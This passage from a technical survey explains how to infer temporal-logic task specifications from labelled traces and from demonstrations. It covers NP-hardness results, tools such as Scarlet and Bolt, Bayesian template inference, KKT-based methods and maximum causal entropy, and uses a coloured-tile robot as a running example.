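| G and ∧ | the first letter is a, or every letter is a |
| F and ∨ | the first letter belongs to one set, or a letter from another set occurs somewhere |

Learning is easy in these fragments because there are few different formulas to try. With X, F and G, five letters and traces of up to 20 steps, an algorithm has to test at most 400 formulas. The last group is a borderline case, because learning with F and ∨ also becomes NP-complete if the alphabet can grow with the data.

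Three traces are enough to show that none of the thirteen fragments can express the robot's task. With "plain" treated as a fifth letter, the traces "plain, yellow" and "plain, plain, yellow" are successes, while "plain, blue, yellow" is a failure because the robot did not dry off. Any formula in these fragments that holds on both successes follows from the first tile being plain and the last being yellow. The failure has the same first and last tiles, so the formula holds on it too.

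In the full set of five operators, the task can take this form:

F yellow ∧ G (plain ∨ yellow ∨ brown ∨ (blue ∧ F brown)).

The formula does not need Until because every trace ends when the robot first reaches yellow, so any later visit to brown must come before yellow. The formula contains two of the operator pairs that make learning hard, F with ∧ and G with ∨. Without negation, even "never touch red" needs G with ∨, because it has to list every permitted colour.

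### A reduction from hitting set

The hardness proofs reduce from known NP-complete problems such as hitting set, which asks for the smallest set that contains at least one member of each given set. A robot that inspects rooms illustrates the proof for F and ∧.

The robot starts in a lobby, 0, and should then pass through rooms 1 to 4 in order. The single positive trace is 01234. There are three negative traces:

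| Negative trace | Rooms skipped |
|---|---|
| 034 | 1 and 2 |
| 014 | 2 and 3 |
| 012 | 3 and 4 |

No room appears in all three sets of skipped rooms, but every set contains room 2 or room 3, so the smallest hitting set has two members.

A hitting set gives a formula directly. For rooms 2 and 3, the formula is F(2 ∧ F3), "visit room 2 and then room 3". It holds on the positive trace and fails on the others because each lacks one of these rooms. This formula has five symbols, and a hitting set of *k* rooms gives one with 3*k* − 1 symbols.

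The other direction takes more work because the smallest separating formula might not be a chain. Mascle and colleagues prove that any separating formula built from F and ∧ can be rewritten as a chain like this one without getting longer. A chain with at most 3*k* − 1 symbols can mention at most *k* rooms. Each negative trace visits its rooms in the right order, so it can violate the chain only by skipping a room that the chain mentions. The rooms in the chain therefore form a hitting set, ignoring the lobby, which every trace contains.

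A fast method for finding the smallest formula would also solve any hitting set problem quickly. The labels show which inspections failed but not which skipped room caused each failure, and the hard part is finding the shortest explanation that covers all the failures.

This proof uses a new letter for every room. To use only three letters, Mascle and colleagues replace each room with a long block of the form abab…, with a c between blocks. In a negative trace, some blocks are slightly shorter. A formula needs many symbols to detect a shorter block, so the smallest formula checks as few blocks as possible. Most of their proof shows that no smaller formula can tell the traces apart.

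They also had to show that the problem is in NP. A size limit of 1,024 takes only 11 bits to write down but allows a formula with 1,024 symbols, so the answer could in principle be exponentially longer than the input and take too long even to check. They prove that if any separating formula exists, there is one of polynomial size.

### Settling for a formula that is nearly smallest

An observer who accepts a formula longer than the smallest can use Mascle and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm for formulas built from X and ∧. Its answer is at most three times as long as the smallest formula. Formulas in this fragment can only fix letters at particular positions. For example, X(b ∧ XXXa) means that the second letter is b and the fifth is a. The size of such a formula is its last fixed position plus 2 for every fixed letter after the first, so this one has size 5 + 2 = 7.

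The algorithm finds the positions where all the positive traces agree and notes which negative traces each position would rule out. It then repeatedly picks the position that rules out the most remaining negative traces. It does this once for every possible last position and keeps the shortest result. If the last position in the shortest possible formula is *L*, that formula has at least *L* symbols. The algorithm can fix at most *L* letters within the first *L* positions, so its formula has at most *L* + 2(*L* − 1) symbols, which is less than three times the length of the shortest possible formula.

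Mascle and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this fragment can achieve an approximation ratio below some constant greater than 1. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that the best possible ratio was log(*n*), where *n* is the number of negative traces. They corrected this in the current version because the old proof showed only that minimising the number of fixed letters is hard, while formula size also counts the steps needed to reach the last fixed letter.

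This guarantee is of little use to an observer of the robot, because a formula that fixes positions cannot express "brown at some point before yellow". Formulas with F and ∧ can express it, but if the alphabet can grow with the data, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio clearly below the natural logarithm of the number of negative traces unless P = NP. That logarithm is about 6.9 for 1,000 traces and grows with the number of traces. For X and ∨, an algorithm achieves a ratio of twice the alphabet size plus one. Nobody has found a guarantee for the other hard fragments.

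### Formulas with few binary operators

Mascle and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the until operator. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, prove hardness for LTL with until and negation in a slightly different setting, where traces are infinite and several facts can hold at once. In their proof, each trace repeats one combination of facts forever. Temporal operators don't help on such traces, so the only difficulty is choosing which facts to join with "or".

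This suggests that the difficulty comes from the operators that join two formulas rather than from the temporal ones. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, tested this by separating unary operators, which apply to one formula (¬, X, F and G), from binary operators, which join two (∧, ∨, U and others). If a formula may use any number of binary operators, the problem is NP-complete no matter which binary operators are allowed. If the number of binary operators is fixed in advance, the problem can be solved with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input, and therefore in polynomial time.

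A rough count for finite traces, leaving out negation, shows why. Any chain of X, F and G simplifies to one of a few standard forms, so there are only about 80 different chains on traces of up to 20 steps. A formula with *b* binary operators has 2*b* + 1 places where a chain can go, which gives about 80^(2*b*+1) ways to fill them. For one binary operator this is 512,000. The robot's original formula has four (two ∧, one → and one U), which gives about 10^17. For any fixed *b* the number is polynomial in the length of the traces, but the exponent grows with *b*. Limiting the number of binary operators therefore makes learning tractable in theory, but in practice it helps only when the limit is one or two.

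### Trying every formula in order of size

The simplest algorithm for the general problem tries all formulas, starting with the shortest. For each formula and trace, it stores a row of bits, one per step. Each bit records whether the formula holds on the part of the trace that starts at that step. To evaluate a longer formula, the algorithm combines the stored rows of its parts instead of rereading the traces.

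Mascle and colleagues bound the running time by counting formulas. A formula of size *k* is a tree with *k* nodes. There are at most 4^*k* tree shapes, and each node holds a letter or one of the five operators. With |Σ| letters in the alphabet, this gives at most 4^*k* × (|Σ| + 5)^*k* = (4|Σ| + 20)^*k* formulas. Evaluating each formula takes time proportional to *n* × ℓ, where *n* is the number of traces and ℓ is the length of the longest.

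For three letters the bound is 32^*k*, or about 3.4 × 10^7 formulas at size 5 and 1.1 × 10^15 at size 10. The exact counts are much lower, at 1,731 formulas of size 5 or less and about 20 million of size 10 or less, but they still grow exponentially. Around size 10, each additional symbol multiplies the number by about seven. With the five tiles as letters, the negation-free formula for the robot's task has 14 symbols, and there are about 70 billion shorter formulas to try before it.

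For a fixed alphabet, the exponential part of the bound depends only on the size of the formula. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, and the search works well on long traces or many traces if the goal has a short formula.

### How current tools go further

One way to avoid listing formulas is to use a SAT solver, which searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of constraints. Neider and Roy describe a method that Neider and Gavran introduced in 2018. For each size *n* = 1, 2, 3, ..., the method writes a set of constraints that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size *n* separates the traces. Some constraints ensure that the variables describe a well-formed formula, and the rest ensure that this formula holds on the positive traces and fails on the negative ones. The first *n* with a solution gives a smallest formula, which the method reads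 from the variables' values. The method covers all of LTL, including until and negation, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

Scarlet, a tool from 2022, searches only for Boolean combinations of formulas that describe events in order, such as F(p ∧ X(q ∧ Xr)). It outputs a separating formula as soon as it finds one, then looks for shorter ones. If the search finishes, the last output is the smallest separating formula in this class. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scarlet does not reliably learn formulas with more than 15 symbols.

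A third approach, published by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger in 2024, runs the enumeration on a graphics processor, which suits the rows of bits because it can do many simple operations at once. On the trace aabaa, for example, the formula a has the row 11011. To get the row for Xa, the program shifts this one place to the left and fills the gap with 0, which gives 10110. The program also discards any formula whose rows match those of an earlier one, since the two would behave identically in every larger formula. Even so, the number of formulas and the memory for their rows grow so quickly that Bathie and colleagues find it hard to get much beyond size 8 by enumeration alone.

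Their own tool, Bolt, enumerates formulas up to size 8 on an ordinary processor and then stops using temporal operators. From then on, it only joins the formulas it already has with ∧ and ∨ until the result separates the traces. They call this second problem Boolean set cover. It is NP-complete as well, but good approximate methods are fast, partly because the pool of formulas shrinks a lot at this point:

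- Only the first bit of each row still matters, since it shows whether the formula holds on the whole trace. On 780 randomly chosen tasks, merging formulas with the same first bits reduced the pool by a factor of 3.5 on average.
- Bolt can drop a formula if another one is no longer and classifies all the same traces correctly. A quick, incomplete check for this reduced the pool by a further factor of 3.5 to 6.6, depending on how thorough it was.

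Bolt then builds larger combinations and keeps only the 100 best of each size, judged by how many traces they classify correctly. If none of them separates the positive traces from the negative ones, it splits one of the two sets in half, solves each half separately and joins the results. It always finds a separating formula if the pool allows one, but not necessarily the smallest.

The robot's task suits this method because each of its three clauses, "reach yellow", "never touch red" and "dry off before yellow", has a formula of at most eight symbols. The first stage would produce all three formulas, and the second would only have to join them with two ∧ operators. A goal with a single long clause and deeply nested temporal operators would be harder to split.

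Bathie and colleagues compared the tools on 15,595 tasks, with a 60-second limit on each. Traces had 16, 32 or 64 steps. Each task had 5, 20 or 100 positive traces, and the number of negative traces also took one of three values. The graphics-processor program cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more, so it was compared on fewer tasks.

| Tasks | Tool | Solved | Average time on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
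| all 15,595 | Scarlet | 11,468 | 4.21 s |
| all 15,595 | Bolt | 14,374 | 2.05 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | graphics processor | 10,948 | 2.48 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Bolt | 10,259 | 2.56 s |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was at least as short in 98% of cases. The results depend heavily on the type of goal. Bolt solved all 2,160 tasks whose goal was a nested series of untils, while Scarlet solved 1,188. Scarlet did better on plain lists of things that must each happen at some point, which fit its fragment, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks to Bolt's 1,082.

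In the group of tasks hardest for Scarlet, each task had one positive trace and many negative ones that differed from it in only a few places. Scarlet solved 3 of these 500 tasks, and Bolt solved 304. Several of the hardness proofs by Mascle and colleagues use samples of this kind, so practical tools can encounter inputs like the worst cases in the theory.

### Separating the traces is not the same as finding the goal

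In these tests, "solved" means that the tool returned some formula that separates the traces, but an observer who wants to know the goal needs the right formula. Bathie and colleagues generated most of the traces from known formulas, but they measured speed and size, not how often a tool recovered the original formula.

A few labelled traces may fit many formulas. Ten traces can be labelled in only 1,024 ways, so the 20 million formulas of size 10 or less over three letters average at least 19,000 per labelling, though many are equivalent. Choosing the smallest formula does not always help. For the three tile traces above, one of the smallest separating formulas with negation is G ¬blue, "never touch blue", which is wrong because the robot may get wet as long as it dries off. The successful trace "plain, blue, brown, yellow" would rule this formula out, but someone has to provide it.

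### What the labels cost

Learning from labelled traces also requires someone who can recognise success. This is a reasonable assumption when a person can tell a good run from a bad one but finds it hard to write down the rule. An observer trying to work out what an unfamiliar agent wants can't be assumed to have this ability, since anyone who could label the traces would already know the goal well enough to apply it. A person who can label traces could also answer further questions about new ones, which a later section covers.

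Negative examples can be hard to obtain even when someone is available to label them. Neider and Roy note that for autonomous vehicles and medical devices, collecting failures may be impossible or dangerous. Without negative traces, the smallest formula that fits the data is "true", which is uninformative because it holds on every trace. One remedy is to limit the formula's size and ask for one that is as specific as possible, meaning that no strictly stronger formula within the limit holds on all the positive traces.

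People also mislabel traces. The methods above look for a formula that fits every label, so a single wrong label can make them return a longer formula or none at all. Gaglione and colleagues adapted the SAT method in 2022 by making agreement with the labels optional, so that the solver looks for the formula that misclassifies the fewest traces.

Labels also replace information that the agent model would have used. In the original puzzle, an observer with an agent model can infer the drying clause from the robot's detour. A learner that uses labels treats the same trace only as a failure, because the record ends before the robot recharges. It does not use the robot's intended moves or the direct route that the robot did not take.

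## Temporal formulas inferred from unlabelled demonstrations

Without labels, the observer has no negative traces, so the smallest formula that fits is "true". Any condition that happened to hold in every demonstration, such as "never visit the top-left square", also fits. A formula that allows only the observed traces fits too, but it would count every new route as a failure.

The observer therefore needs a reason to prefer formulas that rule out some of what the agent could have done. Researchers have tried scoring a formula higher for each clause the demonstrations satisfy, comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, and assuming that the demonstrator takes detours only for a reason.

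### A reward for every clause

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, consider only goals that join three kinds of clause with "and":

- **Global:** a condition always holds, G *c*.
- **Eventual:** if a subtask applies, the agent completes it at some point, π → F *w*.
- **Ordering:** if subtask *w*₁ applies, the agent does not complete *w*₂ until it has completed *w*₁, π → (¬*w*₂ U *w*₁).

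The observer knows the possible conditions and subtasks in advance and must infer which clauses belong to the goal. The prior includes each global and eventual clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the orderings. The first puts all subtasks in a single chain. The second shuffles them and cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask. The third arranges them in trees, where a subtask must come before everything below it but siblings can come in any order.

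Unusually, the likelihood involves no agent model. A formula with *N* clauses has 2^*N* combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all combinations are equally likely, a trace satisfies the formula by chance with probability 1/2^*N*. A demonstration that satisfies it therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2^*N*, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood as long as the demonstration still satisfies the formula. The same principle explains why someone who hears the numbers 20, 40 and 70 thinks of multiples of ten rather than whole numbers. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a very small likelihood, which Shah and colleagues set so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations.

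As with labelled traces, scoring a formula requires no planning. But the likelihood treats each clause as if it held by chance half the time, independently of the others, and clauses are rarely independent. A chain of four subtasks has six ordering clauses, one for each pair, so its likelihood gains a factor of 64 per demonstration. A random order would match the chain one time in 24, so the likelihood overstates the evidence for long chains.

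Even with the template, the second prior covers about 202 million formulas for a task with one global condition and eight subtasks. Shah and colleagues explore them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which randomly changes the current formula and accepts or rejects each change using the ratio of the new and old formulas' posteriors. The unknown denominator in Bayes' rule cancels in that ratio. Over a long enough run, the share of time spent on each formula approaches its posterior probability, but the 10,000 samples used here are not guaranteed to be enough.

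In a simulated test, an agent had to avoid five threats and visit four or five places, sometimes in a required order. When it had to visit four places in a fixed order, the method recovered the exact goal with the second prior and enough demonstrations. The tree prior found more of the correct orderings when there were few demonstrations but still missed some after 30, even though it allows a single chain. In the two tasks with five places, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates under both priors after ten demonstrations. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. An earlier program that tries formulas from shortest to longest did not finish within 24 hours once it was allowed five clauses.

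Six participants set a dinner table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. They had to place the pieces required for the meal, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the second prior, the true formula was always among the top five. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between inferred and true formulas in both domains, measured as the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either.

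With all 71 demonstrations, however, the most probable formula had an extra clause requiring the fork to come before the spoon. People did this in 67 of the demonstrations, but only out of habit. Under the stated weights, the four exceptions should have ruled the clause out. The clause gains 67 factors of two from the demonstrations that fit it, but loses about 256 factors of two from the exceptions if the true 12-clause formula fits every demonstration. Either the sampler missed the better formula or the penalty was weaker in practice than intended. A separate test on 24 labelled air-combat simulations also produced unnecessary clauses. The formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, apparently because weapon release and low losses often occurred together.

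### A template posterior for the coloured tiles

Suppose the observer knows that the robot has to reach yellow and uses the second prior for the rest. "Never touch red" has prior probability 0.8. For brown and yellow, "brown first" has probability 0.35, "yellow first" has 0.35 and "no required order" has 0.3. The observer then sees three demonstrations in which the robot crosses water, dries off on brown and reaches yellow without touching red. These all but eliminate "yellow first", which leaves four goals:

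| Goal | Clauses | Prior | After 1 trace | After 3 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach yellow | 1 | 0.06 | 3% | under 1% |
| reach yellow, never red | 2 | 0.24 | 27% | 9% |
| reach yellow, brown first | 2 | 0.07 | 8% | 3% |
| reach yellow, never red, brown first | 3 | 0.28 | 62% | 88% |

The last row's value after three traces is 0.28 × (2³)³, or 143.36, divided by the total for all four goals, 163.68. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives the same score to every formula the demonstrations satisfy. With that likelihood, the last goal would stay at 43% however many such traces the observer saw, because all four goals fit all of them. In their tests, it favoured simple, uninformative formulas that already had a high prior.

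In a fourth demonstration, the robot stays dry and goes straight to yellow. This violates "brown first", and the observer's posterior for "reach yellow, never red" jumps to 98%. But the robot's real goal also includes drying off after touching blue, which no formula in the template can express. The template evaluates π at the first step, so a clause can depend on whether the robot starts out wet but not on whether it gets wet later.

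The calculation also leaves out what the robot could have done instead, so an available shortcut that the robot did not take would not change any number in the table. The maximum causal entropy likelihood in the next section includes these alternatives.

### Comparison with an agent that acts at random

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) score a formula by how much better the demonstrator satisfies it than an agent that acts at random. The formula "True" gets no credit because the random agent satisfies it equally well.

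One method measures how badly a trace violates a formula by counting the steps that would have to be deleted for the rest to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the formula is "never touch red", the robot touches red at steps 3 and 7, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The violation cost is then 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.21. Unlike a yes-or-no test, this cost distinguishes a robot that touches red once from one that never leaves it. The formula's score is the violation cost minus a random agent's expected cost, and lower scores are better. If the random agent's expected cost is 2.5, the score is 1.21 − 2.5 = −1.29.

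To find the random agent's cost, the method first converts the formula into a Rabin automaton, which reads infinite traces. The automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set finitely often and the second infinitely often. The method then builds the product of the world and the automaton. At each step, the automaton either reads the new state or skips it at a cost of 1. Repeated updates over the product give the expected cost from every state. Because demonstrations are finite, Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the record ends, so that it gets no credit for unobserved behaviour.

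One version of the score uses only the states the demonstrator visited. The other uses the demonstrator's actions, and computes the expected cost of an agent that takes the observed actions in states where there are any and acts at random in all other states.

For example, the choice of score matters in a two-state world where the agent wants to always be in the good state, but its only useful action, "try", succeeds 1% of the time. In the demonstrations it always tries and almost always fails. With the state-based score, the correct formula, "always good", was among the best candidates in only 2 of 20 runs. In most runs the only best candidate was "always false", which no trace can satisfy. With the action-based score, the correct formula was among the best candidates in all 20 runs.

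Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas using genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of formulas and keeps the best. Each run used a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations and considered only formulas that begin with G. The researchers evaluated formulas on both score and length, and the resulting candidates were those that no other formula beat on both.

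The second test was a vacuum-cleaning robot with 77 states and five actions. The demonstrator's formula required it to vacuum at each next step until the room was clean. The search generated this formula but rejected it in favour of "at every step, the room will be clean now or later", which was shorter and scored slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that the still simpler "the room is always clean" would produce the same behaviour and arguably describes the demonstrator better. On this evidence, the original formula cannot be identified.

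A run with the action-based score took about nine hours to evaluate roughly 5,000 formulas, at 6.6 seconds each, for a world barely larger than the robot's 64-square grid. The time for each update grows with the square of the number of world states, multiplied by the number of automaton states and actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also note that ordinary reward functions can express both of their test goals, and inverse reinforcement learning would probably find those rewards faster.

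### Detours as evidence

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some quantity low, such as the length of its path. A detour, for example, then suggests that the formula requires it. Their method works for robots that move continuously, and it learns both where the relevant regions are and how the formula combines them.

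The regions come from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem under standard assumptions. Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of a path *x*, and let the constraint be *g*(*x*) ≤ 0. Besides satisfying the constraint, an optimal path has some number λ ≥ 0 for which

∇*c* + λ∇*g* = 0 and λ*g* = 0.

The first equation means that any change that would further reduce the cost would also move the path toward violating the constraint. The second means that a constraint can prevent such a change only where the path touches its boundary.

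Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (2, 0) by way of (1, 1), although the straight line is shorter. The observer suspects that it had to visit a region *y* ≥ *h* and wants to find *h*, so *g* = *h* − *y*. Moving the middle point up would lengthen the path at a rate of √2, and ∇*g* in that direction is −1. The first equation gives √2 − λ = 0, so λ = √2. Since λ is not zero, *g* must be zero, so *h* = 1, the height at which the robot turned back. Chou and colleagues solve for *h* and λ given the path, whereas a planner would solve for the path given *h*. For demonstrations that are only roughly optimal, they minimise the errors in the two equations instead of requiring them to be zero.

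These conditions are not enough to find the structure of the formula. A robot that visits two regions by the shortest route also satisfies "visit region 1 or region 2", and it satisfies "true". But if either region were enough, the robot could have saved distance by visiting only one. Chou and colleagues use this reasoning in a loop:

1. Find a formula of the current size, together with its regions, that holds on every demonstration, fails on every counterexample found so far and satisfies the KKT conditions.
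2. Look for a cheaper trajectory that satisfies this formula under the same known constraints as the demonstration, including its starting point.
3. If its cost is below *c*/(1 + δ), where *c* is the cost of the demonstration, add it to the counterexamples and return to step 1.
4. If no formula of this size is left, allow one more symbol. If no demonstration has a cheaper alternative, stop.

δ limits how far the demonstration's cost *c* can exceed the optimum. With δ = 0.2, *c* is at most 20% above it. Any trajectory with cost below *c*/1.2 must therefore violate the true formula, because if it satisfied the formula, *c* would be more than 20% above the optimum.

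In the coloured-tile example, suppose water fills the corridor to yellow. The robot enters the water, leaves to dry off on brown and reaches yellow after 9 steps, although going straight through would have taken 5. The candidate "reach yellow, never touch red" allows the 5-step route. With δ = 0.2 the threshold is 7.5 steps, so the method marks the 5-step route as a failure and rejects the candidate for allowing it. The method thus uses its assumption about route length to generate negative traces, which someone would have to provide if it learned from labelled data.

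Step 1 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It extends the encoding that SAT-based tools use for labelled traces, with the demonstrations as positive traces and the counterexamples as negative ones. Solving it can also take exponential time.

Further constraints reduce the number of rounds the loop needs. If a demonstration touches the boundary of a region and could achieve a better objective value if it didn't have to, then removing that contact must make the formula false. Chou and colleagues call this condition spec-optimality and prove that every globally optimal demonstration satisfies it. When the task is to visit several places in any order, these constraints can be enough to identify the formula without any counterexamples.

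The loop returns the shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal, provided that the grammar contains such a formula, the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, and the planner always finds a better trajectory if there is one. For the robots with complicated dynamics, the planner starts from a simplified model and does not meet the last requirement. It may miss a better trajectory, and the loop could then accept a formula that is too weak.

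Chou and colleagues tested the method on three multi-stage tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| point robot: mug, then coffee machine, then goal, avoiding two obstacles | 2, on different floor plans | true formula | not reported |
| seven-joint arm: press tap button, grasp cup, deliver it without tilting | 2, by people in virtual reality | true formula at the third attempt | 30 minutes per attempt |
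| quadrotor: visit three regions and avoid a building | 4 | true formula, regions and cost weights | 44 minutes |

In the first task, one demonstration was not enough. An observer can learn an ordering only from situations where following it takes extra effort. On one floor plan, the shortest route to the goal already passed the coffee machine, so the observer could not tell whether that order was required. On the other, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine, and this longer route revealed the rule.

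The arm's first candidate formula allowed the button and the cup in either order and applied the tilt limit only from the moment the cup reached the customer. Lower-cost trajectories ruled out both mistakes in turn. The final formula did not mention a second cup or an alternative hand-over area. Both demonstrations passed through that area, but doing so had not increased the cost, so the formula did not need to explain it. In the quadrotor task, the method confused the building with one of the regions to visit when given a single demonstration, and a second demonstration corrected this.

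### Errors in the record

All three methods assume that the traces are accurate. If a sensor wrongly reports that the robot is on red for one step, the template method counts this as a violation of "never touch red". Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost is less sensitive to such an error, because deleting that step makes the trace satisfy the formula.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, address such errors. Their demonstrations are labelled, and the uncertainty is about what happened in each trace. They assume that at most *k* facts in a trace are wrong, where a fact is the truth value of one proposition at one step, and replace each trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most *k* facts. A solver then looks for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in every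 group, except for a limited share of groups where it may fail.

The groups grow quickly with *k*. A trace of 10 steps with three propositions has 30 facts, so its group contains 31 traces for *k* = 1 and 31,931 for *k* = 4. The solver has to evaluate the formula on every trace in the group.

Fahim and colleagues' method did not recover the exact formula in any of ten tests. One true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests on this rule, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and omits the temperature and the delay. An existing tool that assumes accurate traces did worse, with answers such as "it is hot at the next step". However, the new method had also been given a list of propositions that the formula must contain. When the existing tool was given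 the same list, it returned the same formula as the new method in four of the ten tests, so much of the improvement may come from this hint. The new method took up to 73 seconds, while the existing tool took at most about 8. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The methods for unlabelled traces need different knowledge and make different assumptions about the demonstrator:

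| Method | What the observer must know | What the demonstrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | possible conditions and subtasks, and how to recognise them | succeed almost every time |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | all states and transition probabilities | do better than chance |
| Chou and colleagues | how the robot moves, the number of regions, the form of the cost and the limit δ | succeed every time at a cost within the limit |

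If the true goal is outside the template, Shah and colleagues' posterior does not reveal this, because the probabilities still add up to 1. More data can even make the observer more confident in the wrong formula, as with the coloured tiles. Adding a clause for "after blue, brown before yellow" would fix that case, but someone would first have to think of it. Chou and colleagues' grammar is much broader and could express the drying clause if blue and brown were among the regions. If no formula in the grammar explains the demonstrations, their loop has no stopping rule, so it keeps trying longer formulas and may eventually accept one that fits by accident.

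A careless demonstrator creates a different problem for Chou and colleagues' method. If the robot has no need to dry off but wanders over brown anyway, it might take 9 steps instead of 5, which is 80% above the optimum. An observer who assumes δ = 0.2 will treat the 5-step route as a failure and may conclude that the detour was required. Assuming δ = 1 avoids this mistake but sets the threshold at 4.5 steps, so the observer can no longer use the 5-step route as a counterexample when the robot does need to dry off. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations, and they used 0.7 for the two people who guided the arm.

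A demonstrator's caution can also be mistaken for a rule. If a person takes a longer path than necessary to keep well away from a hot stove, inference from the KKT conditions would place the edge of the forbidden region too far out. Chou and colleagues leave this kind of suboptimality to future work.

Failed attempts are even harder for two of the methods to handle. In the original tile puzzle, the trace ends before the robot reaches yellow, so it violates the robot's own goal. Under Shah and colleagues' likelihood, the trace would be strong evidence against that goal. Chou and colleagues' method would exclude the goal, since its formula has to hold on every demonstration. Kasenberg and Scheutz's action-based score could still use the trace, because it depends on the moves the robot chose and their expected results.

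## Task automata inferred with decision diagrams

To learn from failed attempts, an observer needs a likelihood based on the moves the robot chose. For a goal that depends on history, computing this likelihood can mean working through a tree with 8 × 10^16 leaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia found a way to compute it without building the tree. Their method scores one goal at a time, so Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues later added a search that uses the demonstrations to suggest which goals to score.

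### A goal as a set of traces

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define a goal φ as a set of traces, each τ steps long, and a trace achieves the goal if it belongs to the set. Each trace records the action and resulting state at every step, so φ is a subset of (*A* × *S*)^τ, where *A* is the set of actions and *S* is the set of states. Joining two goals with "and" gives the set of traces that belong to both.

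This definition works for formulas, automata and programs, but it only covers goals that a trace either achieves or doesn't achieve within τ steps, which excludes "run as fast as possible". However, an earlier paper, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), points out that "win the race" leads to the same behaviour if every step carries some risk of losing.

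### Why maximum entropy makes the agent too optimistic

The 2017 paper used the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the demonstrator achieves the goal with probability *p*. Many probability distributions over traces have this success rate, and the principle picks the most random one, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond *p*. The result is a simple formula. Let *q* be the probability that an agent acting at random achieves the goal. Then, compared with the random agent,

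- each successful trace is *p*/*q* times as likely
- each failed trace is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) times as likely.

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, a success is nine times as likely and a failure one ninth as likely. The observer only has to compute *q*, which doesn't require planning. But the formula depends only on whether the trace succeeded, so if the demonstrator is better than random, a failure counts against the goal no matter which moves led to it.

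The formula also assumes that chance plays little part, because it changes the probabilities of whole traces, including the effects of the wind. Suppose a robot has one move left and success is worth λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. It can take a bridge that always leads to yellow, or jump, which works half the time. Maximum entropy weights each trace by its chance of occurring, times exp(λ) if it succeeds. This gives 9 for the bridge, 4.5 for a successful jump and 0.5 for a failed one. The model therefore predicts that the robot jumps with probability 5/14, or 36%, and that 90% of its jumps succeed, as if the robot could influence an outcome that is really 50% chance.

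Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use maximum causal entropy instead. Among all policies that achieve the goal with probability *p*, this principle picks the one whose actions are the most random given only what has already happened. Let ξ be the trace so far and *s* its last state. The policy follows from the soft Bellman equations, the rules used earlier on the tree of histories:

*Q*(ξ, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(ξ, *a*, *s*′), summed over the possible next states *s*′

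*V*(ξ) = ln Σ exp(*Q*(ξ, *a*)), summed over the actions *a*, if the trace is unfinished

*V*(ξ) = λ if the trace is complete and achieves the goal, and 0 if it is complete and does not

P(*a* | ξ) = exp(*Q*(ξ, *a*) − *V*(ξ))

These would be the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal agent if a maximum replaced the "ln Σ exp". They differ from maximum entropy in the first line, which averages the outcomes with their true probabilities. The jump is now worth half of ln 9, which is ln 3, so the weights are 9 for the bridge and 3 for the jump. The robot jumps 25% of the time and expects half of its jumps to fail.

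Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the two models on the failed trace of the robot that tries to reach yellow while avoiding red. They assumed 15 steps and a success rate of 0.9. Under the causal model, the trace was more than three times as likely given the true goal as given "avoid red", "reach yellow" or no goal. The older model ranked all three goals below no goal as explanations of the trace, with the true goal last, just behind "reach yellow".

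### From a tree to a diagram

Only the causal likelihood requires the huge tree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid it with a reduced ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure developed for checking circuits and other logical functions. A BDD reads a string of bits in a fixed order, branches on each one and ends in "yes" or "no".

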